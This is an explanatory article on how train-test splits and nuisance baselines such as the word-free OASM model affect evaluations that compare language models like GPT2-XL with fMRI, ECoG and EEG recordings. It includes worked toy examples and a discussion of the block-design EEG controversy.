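# Nuisance baselines and train-test splits in evaluating encoding models, probes and representational similarity

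## What encoding models, probes and similarity analyses measure

Encoding models, probes and representational similarity analysis are methods for studying what an artificial neural network represents. An encoding model predicts a recorded response, such as activity in a small patch of brain, from the network's activations. A probe predicts a label, such as the topic of a sentence, from the same activations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how far apart the same stimuli are in two systems' representations. Neuroscientists use these methods to compare language models with people, and machine learning researchers use them to find out what information a network holds.

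Nuisance variables can produce a good score on one of these methods, even though researchers often read such a score as evidence of what the network computes. These are variables that the researchers' claim is not about, such as time, position in a text and sentence length. For example, brain activity may be similar for two sentences that a participant reads seconds apart, whatever the sentences mean, because the recorded signal changes slowly. Researchers guard against nuisance variables partly through the train-test split, the choice of which samples to hold back for testing. They can also build a nuisance baseline, a model that contains only nuisance variables, and score it in the same way as the network.

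### Turning text and scans into numbers

A language model such as GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for it, called activations, one per artificial unit. GPT2-XL, the main version of GPT-2 in the brain studies below, has 48 layers with 1,600 activations per token in each. It is a transformer, a network design in which a token's activations also depend on other tokens in the text. In GPT-2, they depend only on the token itself and those before it, and the network is trained to predict the next token.

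Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres across, and records the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal in each one. This signal lags neural activity by several seconds and blurs it over time. The repetition time (TR) is the interval between successive scans.

One scan or sentence usually covers several tokens, so the researcher has to reduce the tokens' activations to a single list, commonly by keeping only the last token's activations, averaging over the tokens, or adding them up. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), the main example in what follows, compared 43 language models with brain recordings and used the last token's activations.

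### The linear encoding model and its score

With one row of activations for every brain sample, the standard encoding model is a linear regression:

y = Xw + e

Here y holds the responses of one voxel, one number per sample. X has a row for each sample and a column for each unit of the network, w holds one weight per unit, and e is the part of y that the weighted sum doesn't explain. Each voxel gets its own regression. For example, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, fitted one for each voxel in each of 304 people who had listened to short stories, using activations from the eighth layer of a 12-layer GPT-2 as X. The procedure is the same when y holds the activations of a unit in another artificial network.

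Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the data at hand. That is risky when there are more weights than samples. In the larger experiment of the main fMRI dataset, four fifths of the sentences come to about 307, against 1,600 weights for a layer of GPT2-XL, so the regression can pass through every training point, noise included. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which minimises

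‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalizes large weights. When λ is zero, the term vanishes and the result is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, and the model fits the training data less accurately but also fits less of the noise. Schrimpf and colleagues used no penalty. Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) used one in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, but they ran the regression in the other direction, predicting the meaning of a text from the voxels.

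A flexible model can fit almost any training data, so it should be judged only on its predictions for other data. Cross-validation is an efficient way to do this with a small dataset. The researcher divides the samples into parts called folds, fits the model on all folds but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has served as the test set. Schrimpf and colleagues used five folds, so each fit used 80% of the stimuli and each test the other 20%. For a ridge model, the researcher can choose λ without using the test fold by running a second round of cross-validation within the training data (nested cross-validation). Besides choosing the number of folds, the researcher must decide which samples go into the same fold.

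Two measures of predictivity are common. Pearson's r is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses: 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they have no linear relation. Out-of-sample R² compares the model with a very dull competitor that always predicts the mean of the training responses:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of the training mean)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model predicts no better than the training mean, and a negative value means it predicts worse. R² can differ sharply from the correlation r, because errors in the scale or offset of the predictions lower R² but not r. Suppose the held-out responses are 1, 2 and 3, the training mean is 2, and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6. Then r = 1, but the model's squared errors add up to 14 and those of the training mean to 2, so R² = 1 − 14/2 = −6. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues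 (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, preferred R² because it can be interpreted as a fraction of variance explained, making it easier to calculate how much one set of features explains beyond another.

Brain recordings are noisy, so no model could reach r = 1. Schrimpf and colleagues divided r by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation any model could achieve. They estimated this ceiling by predicting one participant's responses from those of the other participants, then extrapolating to an infinitely large pool of people.

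### The three methods on four sentences

Take four invented sentences from two short passages, a network with only two units, and one voxel. All the numbers are made up.

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Voxel | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. The clarinet is a woodwind instrument. | 1 | 0 | 1 | clarinet |
| A2. It has a single reed. | 1 | 1 | 3 | clarinet |
| B1. The accordion is a box-shaped instrument. | 3 | 0 | 3 | accordion |
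| B2. It has bellows and a keyboard. | 3 | 1 | 4 | accordion |

For the encoding model, hold out B2 and fit the other three sentences, with no penalty and no constant term. Weights of 1 for unit 1 and 2 for unit 2 reproduce the three training responses exactly. For B2 they predict 3 + 2 = 5, and the recorded response is 4, so the squared error is 1. The training mean is 7/3, which misses by 5/3, a squared error of 25/9. R² is therefore 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. (A correlation would need more than one test sentence.)

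A probe predicts the last column instead of the voxel. On the three training sentences, a cut-off at 2 on unit 1 separates clarinet from accordion, and it also classifies B2 correctly. Real probes work the same way but use more units. Schrimpf and colleagues used a probe to measure how well each language model predicts the next word. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier, over a vocabulary of 50,000 words, on the activations of its last layer.

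RSA lists the distance between every pair of sentences, once for the network and once for the brain, and correlates the two lists without predicting any responses. In the network, sentences from the same passage are 1 apart, sentences at the same place in different passages are 2 apart, and the remaining two pairs are about 2.24 apart. In the voxel, the average distance is 1.5 for each of those three groups, so the correlation is exactly zero. The encoding model did well on the same numbers because it could weight unit 2 twice as heavily as unit 1, whereas plain RSA weights the units equally. An actual study would compute the brain distances over many voxels, but the methods would still differ in this way. Schrimpf and colleagues used distance tables to check their regressions because the tables involve no fitted weights.

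### Three datasets and three claims

Schrimpf and colleagues took their brain data from three earlier experiments, and later work has repeatedly reused the same recordings. The counts below are for the versions that Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. The noise ceilings are from Schrimpf and colleagues.

| Dataset | Recording | Participants | Stimuli | Samples | Recorded responses | Ceiling (r) |
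|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI, reading | 10 | 168 passages of 3 or 4 sentences | 627 sentences | 13,553 voxels | 0.32 |
| Fedorenko2016 | electrodes on the cortex, reading | 5 | 52 sentences of 8 words | 416 words | 97 electrodes | 0.17 |
| Blank2014 | fMRI, listening | 5 | 8 stories of about 5 minutes | 1,317 scans | 60 brain regions | 0.20 |

All three are restricted to the language network, the parts of the brain that respond more strongly when a person reads sentences than when they read lists of nonwords.

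Pereira2018 pools two experiments by Pereira and colleagues, one with 384 sentences and one with 243. Schrimpf and colleagues count nine and six participants, while the original paper lists eight and six. Each experiment covers 24 broad topics with several passages per topic. The topic of musical instruments, for example, has passages on the clarinet, the accordion, the piano and the violin. Each sentence stayed on the screen for 4 seconds, followed by a 4-second pause, with 4 more seconds between passages. The scanner took an image every 2 seconds, but the dataset has a single number per voxel for each sentence. To get this number, the researchers fitted a standard delayed response curve to every presentation and averaged over three repetitions. They shuffled the order of the passages for each participant and session but kept the sentences within a passage together, so those sentences were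 always shown close together in time.

Fedorenko2016 comes from *Neural correlate of the construction of sentence meaning* (Fedorenko et al., 2016), a study of how the brain builds up the meaning of a sentence. Participants read one word at a time, at 450 or 700 milliseconds per word, while electrodes placed directly on the cortex recorded their brain activity (electrocorticography, or ECoG). The response to a word is the average strength of fast electrical activity while the word was on the screen. One participant had 47 of the 97 electrodes.

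Blank, Kanwisher and Fedorenko (2014) recorded the third dataset, Blank2014, for *A functional dissociation between language and multiple-demand systems*, to test whether language regions work separately from regions that many different tasks engage. Each sample is one scan, taken every 2 seconds while a participant listened to a story. Because the BOLD signal lags, analysts pair each scan with the words the participant heard about 4 seconds earlier.

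Schrimpf and colleagues drew three conclusions from these data. The first is that GPT2-XL predicts the brain best across the datasets. It came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016, the two datasets in which people read sentences, whereas earlier generations of models had typically accounted for at most 30 to 50% of the predictable signal. On Blank2014 it reached 32%. These percentages are relative to each dataset's noise ceiling. A score at the ceiling on Pereira2018 is a correlation of about 0.32, which corresponds to roughly a tenth of the variance in the recorded responses. On Blank2014, 32% of a ceiling of 0.20 is a correlation of about 0.06.

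Schrimpf and colleagues also claimed that models which are better at predicting the next word are better at predicting brain activity. The correlation across models was r = 0.44, averaged over datasets. It was significant for Pereira2018 and Blank2014 individually, and positive but not significant for Fedorenko2016. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammaticality or whether one sentence follows from another, showed no such relation. They inferred that the human language system is optimised for prediction, but a moderate correlation across models that also differ in size and design is weak evidence for that conclusion.

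Schrimpf and colleagues also tested untrained networks, whose weights still have their random starting values. Untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51% of the ceiling over the three datasets. Across models, training raised scores by 53% on average, and models that scored well untrained tended to score well after training too (r = 0.74). They concluded that the transformer architecture contributes a good deal to the match with the brain, even before training.

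They checked whether artefacts could explain the untrained models' scores. A random word embedding (a fixed random list of numbers for each word) with as many dimensions as GPT2-XL scored below 15% on average, so a large number of features is not enough by itself to produce such scores. Few word pairs or triples occurred in both the training and the test sentences. Comparing distance tables, which involves no fitting, gave similar results. None of these checks tested the effect of when a participant read a sentence or where the sentence stood in its passage. Hadidi and colleagues examined those variables when they re-tested the claims.

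The example with four invented sentences has the same gap. Unit 1 only distinguishes the clarinet passage from the accordion passage, and unit 2 is 0 for the first sentence of a passage and 1 for the second. A network with no information about clarinets or accordions could have both units, and its R² would still be 0.64. What besides a shared way of processing language could produce the scores that Schrimpf and colleagues found?

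## How temporal autocorrelation leaks through a random split

In most recordings, samples taken close together in time resemble each other more than samples taken far apart. This is called temporal autocorrelation, and researchers usually measure it by correlating a series with a copy of itself shifted by one or more steps. A random split can put one sample in the training set and its neighbour in the test set. A model can then predict the neighbour fairly well without any information about language. This is a form of leakage, in which information about test samples reaches the fitted model through related training samples.

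### Sources of autocorrelation

Successive scans resemble each other partly because the BOLD signal blurs neural activity over time, so several scans pick up the same event. In *LITcoder*, a software library for building encoding models, Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) added earlier stretches of text to the features for each scan. In two of their three datasets, predictions kept improving until the added text reached back about 9 to 12 seconds.

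The scanner's baseline also drifts over minutes. Researchers filter out the slowest changes before the analysis, but much slow variation survives. For Pereira2018, the filter removed fluctuations slower than one cycle per 200 seconds. A four-sentence passage takes about half a minute to present, so a fluctuation that raises the signal for the whole passage gets through. For Blank2014, the filter kept cycles of roughly 11 to 125 seconds. Removing the faster changes makes neighbouring scans more alike. If an ideal filter with these limits were applied to white noise, in which every sample is unrelated to the next, scans 2 seconds apart would have a correlation of about 0.78.

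Brain activity also changes slowly for reasons that have little to do with the text, such as shifts in alertness. Feghhi and colleagues point out that activity irrelevant to the task makes up a large part of all neural activity, and some of it will last as long as it takes to read a passage. Averaging over the three repetitions in Pereira2018 should cancel some of this activity, but not all, because the sentences of a passage appeared together in every repetition.

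Finally, the stimuli change slowly. Four sentences about the clarinet share a topic and many of their words, and a story may stay in one scene for minutes. If a brain region responds to the topic, its responses to those four sentences will be similar because they share one, which is the effect the researcher wants to study. The recording combines all these influences, and we can't tell from the amount of autocorrelation how much each one contributed.

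### Nonsense correlations

Statisticians have known since at least 1926, when Udny Yule published *Why do we sometimes get nonsense-correlations between time-series?*, that slowly changing series can correlate without being related. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives the example of the distance between Neptune and the Sun, which correlates strongly with burglary rates over a certain period. Both series follow a roughly steady trend over those years, and any two steady trends correlate.

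Series that only wander slowly have a milder form of the same problem, because a run of similar values carries little more information than a single value. Climate scientists express this as an effective sample size, in a formula that *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) adapts to the analysis of conversations with language models:

n_eff = n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here n is the number of samples and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring samples. With ρ = 0.8, 100 samples estimate the mean of a series about as precisely as 11 independent ones. For the correlation between two such series, the corresponding formula replaces ρ with the product of their autocorrelations, 0.64, giving the equivalent of about 22 independent samples. Correlations between unrelated series then have a standard deviation of about 0.21, compared with 0.10 for 100 independent samples. A standard significance test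 with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would give a false positive roughly a third of the time.

Harris applied Yule's phrase to brain recordings in a 2020 preprint, *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*. Researchers have since proposed tests for such data, for example in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (2023).

Two series that drift together by chance in one stretch of a recording should not keep doing so in another. Held-out data can therefore expose a chance relation if the test samples come from a separate stretch. If the researcher picks them at random, they lie between the training samples in time. Both series are then at the same high or low point in training and test, so the chance relation carries over.

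### Why test errors must be independent of the training data

The purpose of cross-validation is to estimate how well a model would do on new data. Suppose a recorded test response is f + e, where f is the part that depends on the stimulus and e is everything else, with mean zero and variance σ². Call the model's prediction ŷ. The expected squared error on this test sample is

σ² + E(f − ŷ)² − 2 Cov(e, ŷ)

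The first two terms are the unpredictable noise and the model's error about the stimulus-driven part. The last term is the covariance between the test sample's noise and the prediction, which depends on the noisy training responses. If the test noise is independent of the training noise, the covariance is zero and the estimate is fair. If the two are positively correlated, a model that has fitted the training noise usually gets a lower test error, even though the same fit would increase its error on new data.

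A first-order autoregressive process, which is pure noise, shows how large the effect can be. Each sample is φ times the previous sample plus a fresh random number, scaled so that every sample has variance 1. Adjacent samples correlate at φ, and samples k steps apart correlate at φᵏ. There is no stimulus, so a valid test should give an R² of zero.

Now hold out one sample and keep both its neighbours in the training set. By symmetry, the best linear prediction is some weight b times the sum of the two neighbours. Each neighbour correlates with the held-out sample at φ, and the neighbours correlate with each other at φ², so the squared error is

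1 − 4bφ + 2b²(1 + φ²)

This is smallest when b = φ/(1 + φ²), and substituting that value leaves an error of 1 − 2φ²/(1 + φ²). The predictable share of the variance is therefore

2φ² / (1 + φ²)

For φ = 0.8 this is 0.78, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.88 between the predictions and pure noise. In this process, samples further away don't improve the prediction once both neighbours are available.

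If the nearest training samples are ten steps away on each side, the same derivation holds with φ¹⁰ in place of φ, so the predictable share is 2φ²⁰/(1 + φ²⁰), or about 0.02.

A shuffled split assigns samples to training or test at random, regardless of where their neighbours go. With five folds, each neighbour of a test sample has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so both neighbours are there 64% of the time. Most of the remaining test samples have one neighbour in training and, on the other side, a training sample two or three steps away. Averaged over a long series, the predictable share is still about 0.75. A contiguous split holds out whole passages, stories or stretches of time, so only samples near the edge of a held-out stretch have close neighbours in training.

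### Building a baseline from neighbours alone

The 0.78 is what a model could achieve if it used the neighbouring responses directly. An encoding model only has features of the stimulus, but this turns out to be enough. The prediction of a ridge regression can be written as a weighted sum of the training responses:

ŷ = s (K + λI)⁻¹ y

Here y holds the training responses, K holds the dot products between the feature rows of all pairs of training samples, s holds the dot products between the test sample's row and each training row, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction depends on the features only through these dot products, which measure how similar two rows are. If a network's activations are similar for sentences close in time, the regression can predict the response to a held-out sentence largely from the responses to its neighbours. GPT2-XL's activations probably have this property,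 since sentences in the same passage share a topic and the network processes each one with the preceding sentences as context.

To find out how much such similarity explains on its own, Feghhi and colleagues built the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM), a set of features that contains no words. Hadidi and colleagues later used it to re-test the claims about GPT2-XL. OASM starts as an identity matrix, with one row and one column for every sample, ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At this point every sample has its own column and resembles no other sample.

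The next step is to blur the matrix with a Gaussian filter, which spreads each 1 over the adjacent columns. The blur stays within a block of samples that belong together: a passage in Pereira2018, a sentence in Fedorenko2016 and a story in Blank2014. For two invented passages of three sentences each, with a simple blur that keeps half of each value in place and moves a quarter to either side, the result looks like this. (At the edge of a passage, the quarter that would fall outside stays where it is.)

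| Sentence | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Neighbouring sentences now have similar rows. The dot product of A1 and A2 is about 0.31, and that of A1 and A3 is about 0.06. Rows from different passages share no non-zero columns, so their dot product is exactly zero, hence "orthogonal" in the name.

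Suppose a shuffled split holds out A2 and trains on the other five sentences. With responses measured from the training mean and no penalty, the formula above predicts A2 as 0.45 times the sum of the responses to A1 and A3. For the noise process with φ = 0.8, the best possible weight was 0.49. So OASM exploits autocorrelation in nearly the best possible way, although its features don't include the responses.

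If a contiguous split holds out the whole of passage A, columns 1 to 3 contain only zeros in the training rows, so the regression has no basis for giving them any weight. The held-out rows contain only zeros in columns 4 to 6, the only columns with weights, so the regression predicts the training mean for every held-out sentence. This gives an R² of zero by definition. OASM therefore can't score above zero on a contiguous split, however strong the autocorrelation in the data.

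The only free setting is the width of the blur. Hadidi and colleagues tried 48 widths and kept the one with the best test score. They had chosen the best of GPT2-XL's 48 layers the same way, so both models get equal unfair help. In the earlier analysis by Feghhi and colleagues, the best widths were 2.2 samples for Pereira2018, 1.8 for Fedorenko2016 and 1.5 for Blank2014.

### OASM against GPT2-XL

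Hadidi and colleagues first followed Schrimpf and colleagues' method closely, using shuffled splits, unpenalised regression and the last token's activations. OASM did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. They then repeated the comparison with the average and the sum of the tokens' activations, and with ridge regression, which should favour GPT2-XL because it has more features than OASM. Ridge regression narrowed the gap on Pereira2018, but GPT2-XL did not predict brain activity significantly better than OASM in any of these comparisons.

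The lack of a significant difference means little by itself with so few participants. In the two datasets with five participants, the test can reach significance only if GPT2-XL is ahead in all five. However, GPT2-XL was significantly ahead of OASM by the same test on all three datasets under contiguous splits, where OASM scores zero. Under shuffled splits, OASM usually matched or outperformed GPT2-XL, so GPT2-XL had no clear lead that a larger sample could confirm.

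Two models with equal scores can predict different parts of the signal, so Hadidi and colleagues also fitted a regression with both sets of features to measure the percentage of the variance explained by GPT2-XL that OASM also explained, which they call Ω.

| Dataset | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that OASM also explains | Where adding GPT2-XL to OASM improved predictions significantly |
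|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | over 80% | about 20% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | over 50% | about 30% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | nearly 100% | none of 60 brain regions |

The last column probably makes GPT2-XL look better than it is. The prediction errors are also autocorrelated, which, as Hadidi and colleagues note, makes the significance test too likely to find an improvement.

The differences between the datasets are consistent with autocorrelation. Blank2014 has a sample every 2 seconds and Pereira2018 typically has one every 8, so neighbouring samples in Blank2014 are more alike. Feghhi and colleagues found that OASM's R² on Blank2014 was about 104 times that of GPT2-XL, partly because GPT2-XL explained almost no variance there. The effect was smallest on Fedorenko2016, whose electrodes record electrical activity directly, without the slow blood response. Binhuraib and colleagues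 also found substantially higher scores with shuffled than with contiguous splits on two other fMRI datasets, one recorded while people listened to a 56-minute story and the other while they listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*.

OASM accounts for over 80% of what GPT2-XL predicted in Pereira2018, but Hadidi and colleagues caution that some of the variance OASM predicts is probably linguistic, not drift or wandering attention. Sentences from the same passage are more alike in content than sentences from different passages, and OASM benefits from this similarity without representing any content. These datasets offer no way to separate the linguistic variance from the rest, so we can't tell how much of GPT2-XL's shuffled score came from language. But that score can't be evidence of a shared way of processing language if a model that contains no words can match it.

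### Image classes and blocks of time in EEG

Research on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, can avoid this ambiguity because researchers have been able to remove the real content and see what remains. In the disputed paper, *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato and colleagues trained a neural network to tell from EEG which kind of object a person was looking at. Six participants saw 50 images from each of 40 classes, for half a second per image. They reported an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

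All 50 images of a class appeared consecutively in one 25-second block, with a 10-second pause before the next class. The split put some trials from each block into the training set and others into the test set. A classifier could therefore succeed by recognising the block from any slowly changing feature of the signal that happened to differ between blocks.

Li, Johansen and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways in *Training on the test set?* (2018), later published as *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. On the original data, the released code reached about 93% accuracy even when they gave it only one millisecond of signal from a random moment in each trial. The brain's response to an image unfolds over time, so a classifier that relied on that response should have done much worse.

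They also recorded new data from one participant, once in blocks and once with the classes mixed at random. With the slow parts of the signal left in, a support vector machine classifier was 100% accurate on the blocked recording and 2.7% accurate on the mixed one. They then relabeled the mixed recording, giving every trial in a block the same arbitrary label regardless of the image, and accuracy rose to 100%. These labels had no connection with what the participant saw, so the classifier can only have learned to tell stretches of time apart.

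In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues replied that temporal correlations in EEG last for seconds, whereas the experiment ran over many minutes. They repeated the test with arbitrary block labels and found that accuracy rose by less than 10%, compared with the roughly 50% inflation they attribute to Li and colleagues. They also argued that rapidly mixing the classes suppresses the responses a classifier needs. This objection is reasonable, since weak signals could explain the failure on the mixed recording, but it doesn't explain the success with arbitrary labels. The size of that effect depends on the processing. After Li and colleagues filtered out the slow components, their best classifier got 48% of the arbitrary labels right, which was still far above chance.

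In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put EEG caps on ten watermelons to record signals that contained no brain activity. They recorded each watermelon for more than an hour, cut the recordings into blocks and trials as if the watermelons had taken part in the image experiment, and gave each block one of the 40 class labels. A simple neural network identified the class of held-out trials with 88.8% accuracy. With recordings of people who listened to speech and saw none of the images, its accuracy was 69.8%.

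Xu and colleagues also tested how long the similarity lasts. They trained the network only on the later blocks and tested it on the first six, so none of the available labels was correct. The network assigned 70% of the watermelon trials and 77% of the human trials to the seventh block, the nearest in time, even though that block began about three minutes after the first one ended. If the similarity lasted only a few seconds, the predictions should have been scattered over all the labels. The result counts against the argument that temporal correlations are too short to matter.

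Slow baseline drift is part of the cause. Li and colleagues found that filtering it out of the original image data lowered accuracy from about 93% to about 32%. Xu and colleagues still obtained high accuracy in every frequency band they tried, and they cite earlier work in which the strength of certain brain rhythms stayed correlated for several hundred seconds in people at rest. Filtering can't remove these correlations without also removing the brain's response to the images, because the two occupy the same frequencies.

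Holding out whole blocks removed the effect when each class had several blocks. Xu and colleagues also arranged the watermelon data this way, like an emotion experiment with four classes. Accuracy was 88.7% when the training and test sets shared blocks and 24.7%, about chance, when they didn't. In the image experiment, each participant saw only one block per class, so holding out a block also removes that participant's only training examples of the class.

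## Ways of splitting the data, and what changes with the split

Holding out whole blocks is one of several ways to keep samples related to the test set out of the training set. These methods differ in how far apart they keep training and test samples, which changes how much a model can gain from noise that neighbouring samples share. They also change what a good score means, because it is easier to predict the response to a sentence from the middle of a passage partly used in training than the response to a new story.

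### From shuffled samples to whole stories

Besides shuffled and contiguous splits, researchers use trimmed contiguous splits, which drop the samples next to each boundary, leaving a gap between the training and test data.

The first-order autoregressive process from the previous section, which is pure noise, shows how much these choices matter. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring samples, a linear model could predict at most these shares of the variance:

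| Split | Predictable share of the noise |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, five folds | 0.75 |
| Contiguous, stretches of 10 samples | 0.34 |
| Contiguous, stretches of 100 samples | 0.04 |
| Contiguous, stretches of 100 samples, 5 training samples dropped at each boundary | 0.004 |

A contiguous split leaks only near the edges of a held-out stretch. In a long stretch, the first sample has a training neighbour on one side, which makes 64% of its variance predictable, compared with 11% for the fifth sample. Short stretches leak more because a larger share of their samples is near an edge. Noise that stays correlated for minutes, like the signals from the watermelons, would need a gap much wider than five samples between the training and test data.

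When Binhuraib and colleagues trimmed the folds for the 56-minute story and *The Little Prince*, scores fell below those from ordinary contiguous splits. Their library also includes a baseline for this kind of leakage, which gives samples i and j a similarity of exp(−|i − j|/ℓ), where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Unlike OASM's similarity, which stops at the end of a passage or story, this one continues across the boundary between folds. The baseline can therefore score above zero on a contiguous split, so it is useful for checking whether the gap between training and test data is wide enough.

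The gap also has to allow for how researchers build the features. An encoding model of continuous speech usually combines each scan with the text of the preceding several seconds, so a test scan just after a boundary shares some of its text with the last training scans. The network's context reaches back further. At the three to four tokens per second that Binhuraib and colleagues give for speech, a 512-token context covers between two and three minutes, so activations can stay similar across a gap of a few scans. This similarity causes leakage only if the same pairs of samples also have correlated noise.

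Even with a wide gap, a contiguous split of a single story only tests whether the model can predict another part of that story. The narrator, the characters and much of the vocabulary are the same in training and test. Holding out an entire story is a harder test. For a third dataset, of eight people listening to 26 autobiographical stories, Binhuraib and colleagues tested their models on one further story of about ten minutes. Participants heard it once in each of five sessions, and their responses were averaged across sessions to reduce noise. But repeating one story can't show how well the model would do on others.

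A held-out story still shares with the training stories any pattern that occurs in every story. For example, brain responses may follow a typical course after any story begins. Binhuraib and colleagues dropped the first 50 scans (100 seconds) of the test story to avoid such artefacts.

Studies of films can also test on either a new part of a familiar story or a new story. *Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) used existing recordings of six people watching 8.3 hours of films and drama series, and tested on the last scanning sessions of each title. The test scans were therefore not close in time to any training scans, but the characters and settings were familiar from training. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) trained on some films and tested on another.

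Oota and colleagues varied the length of the clip that a video model received for each scan and found that longer clips predicted brain activity better. With one model, the score rose from 0.67 of the noise ceiling for 3-second clips to 0.94 for 24-second clips. A new clip started every 1.49 seconds, so successive 24-second clips shared 94% of their footage, compared with about half for 3-second clips. Longer clips therefore made neighbouring samples more alike, and under a shuffled split, leakage alone could have raised the score. The stricter split rules out this explanation because it holds out a whole film.

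### Which unit to hold out

The estimate of test error in the previous section is fair only if the noise in the test responses is independent of the noise in the training responses. So the held-out unit must be the unit that the researcher assumes to be independent. If scans within a story share noise but scans from different stories don't, the held-out unit must be a whole story.

Testing a claim may require holding out larger units than dealing with the noise does. In Pereira2018, a researcher could hold out sentences, passages or topics, and Hadidi and colleagues held out passages. Each test fold contained one passage from each of 12 topics, and at least two other passages on each of those topics stayed in the training set. Their score therefore measures how well a model predicts responses to a new passage on a familiar topic.

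*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) held out all the passages on a topic, which halved the raw correlations of trained models compared with a random split of the sentences. The drop combines two effects, because holding out a topic removes both the test sentences' neighbours and every other example on that topic from the training data. Scoring the same models with whole passages held out would separate the two effects.

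In the same study, one recording had only two stories, so AlKhamissi and colleagues cut each story into segments and treated every segment as an independent story. They argue that this keeps context from crossing between training and test. But consecutive segments still share a plot and a narrator, and the slow blood response to the end of one segment continues into the next. Independence is therefore an assumption, and it is less plausible for short segments than for long ones.

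A random split is defensible when the stimuli are isolated and their order is random. The main example is Tuckute2024, a dataset from Tuckute and colleagues. Five people read 1,000 unconnected six-word sentences for 2 seconds each, in a different random order for each person. The researchers averaged the responses over the language network and the five people, leaving one number per sentence.

The noise in each person's recording was still autocorrelated, but because the order was random, sentences read in succession were no more alike in content than any other two. A regression on the network's activations gives most weight to training sentences that resemble the test sentence. Those were usually read much earlier or later, so the shared noise does not systematically improve the predictions. Using a different order for each person also prevents one unlucky order from affecting the whole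 average. If the set contained paraphrases or sentences built from a common template, the researcher would still need a grouped split to keep them on the same side of the split.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) used both kinds of split to compare small GPT-2 networks trained on English stories with others trained on computer code. The folds were random for Tuckute2024 and grouped by context for Pereira2018, Blank2014 and Fedorenko2016. Training on English gave clearly higher scores than training on code for Tuckute2024 (by 0.059 in r) and for the 243-sentence part of Pereira2018 (by 0.053). The advantage was similar with the grouped split, so it doesn't seem to depend on random folds.

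### Settings chosen with the test data

A well-chosen split protects the fitted weights from leakage, but test data can still influence the researcher's other choices, such as the size of the ridge penalty λ. Nested cross-validation prevents this by dividing the training data again to make those choices.

Hadidi and colleagues used nested cross-validation on the eight stories of Blank2014. They set one story aside for testing. Of the other seven, they held out one at a time for validation, fitted the model on the remaining six with each candidate penalty (zero and the powers of two from 1/32 to about 524,000), and scored it on the validation story. They then refitted the model on all seven stories with the best-scoring penalty and tested it once on the eighth. They repeated this procedure with each story as the test story.

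The inner split should follow the same rule as the outer one. Suppose a researcher holds out whole stories for testing but shuffles the scans of the remaining stories to choose the penalty λ. Validation scans then have close neighbours in the training data, so a model that fits the noise does well on them, and the researcher tends to choose too small a λ. The final test is still fair, but the model does worse on it than it could have.

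Normalisation raises a similar issue. Researchers usually rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If they compute the mean and standard deviation from the whole dataset, the test samples influence the features used for training. With hundreds of samples the effect is usually tiny, but it is easy to avoid. Hadidi and colleagues computed both values from the training samples and applied them unchanged to the validation and test samples. Any other step that is fitted to the data, such as reducing the number of features, should also use only the training samples.

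The choice of layer can matter more. Schrimpf and colleagues tested every layer of a network and reported the one with the best test score. Some layers score well by luck, so picking the best one inflates the reported score. If the 48 layers of GPT2-XL were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the best layer would beat the average by about 2.2 standard errors. In practice the errors are correlated across layers, so the bias is smaller. Hadidi and colleagues got nearly identical results when they picked layers with the validation data instead of the test data.

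Other studies avoid choosing a layer by its test score. Parra decided in advance to average the score over all 12 layers. On the 243 sentences from Pereira2018, this gave the 0.053 advantage for English over code, whereas the most favourable layer would have given 0.079. Some layers may represent English better than others, so part of this difference may be real, but a reader who saw only the larger number couldn't tell how much.

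AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 128 units in each network that responded more strongly to sentences than to a control condition in a separate test, much as neuroscientists locate the language network in a person. They did not use the brain data to select the units, and they took the same number of features from every network, whatever its size.

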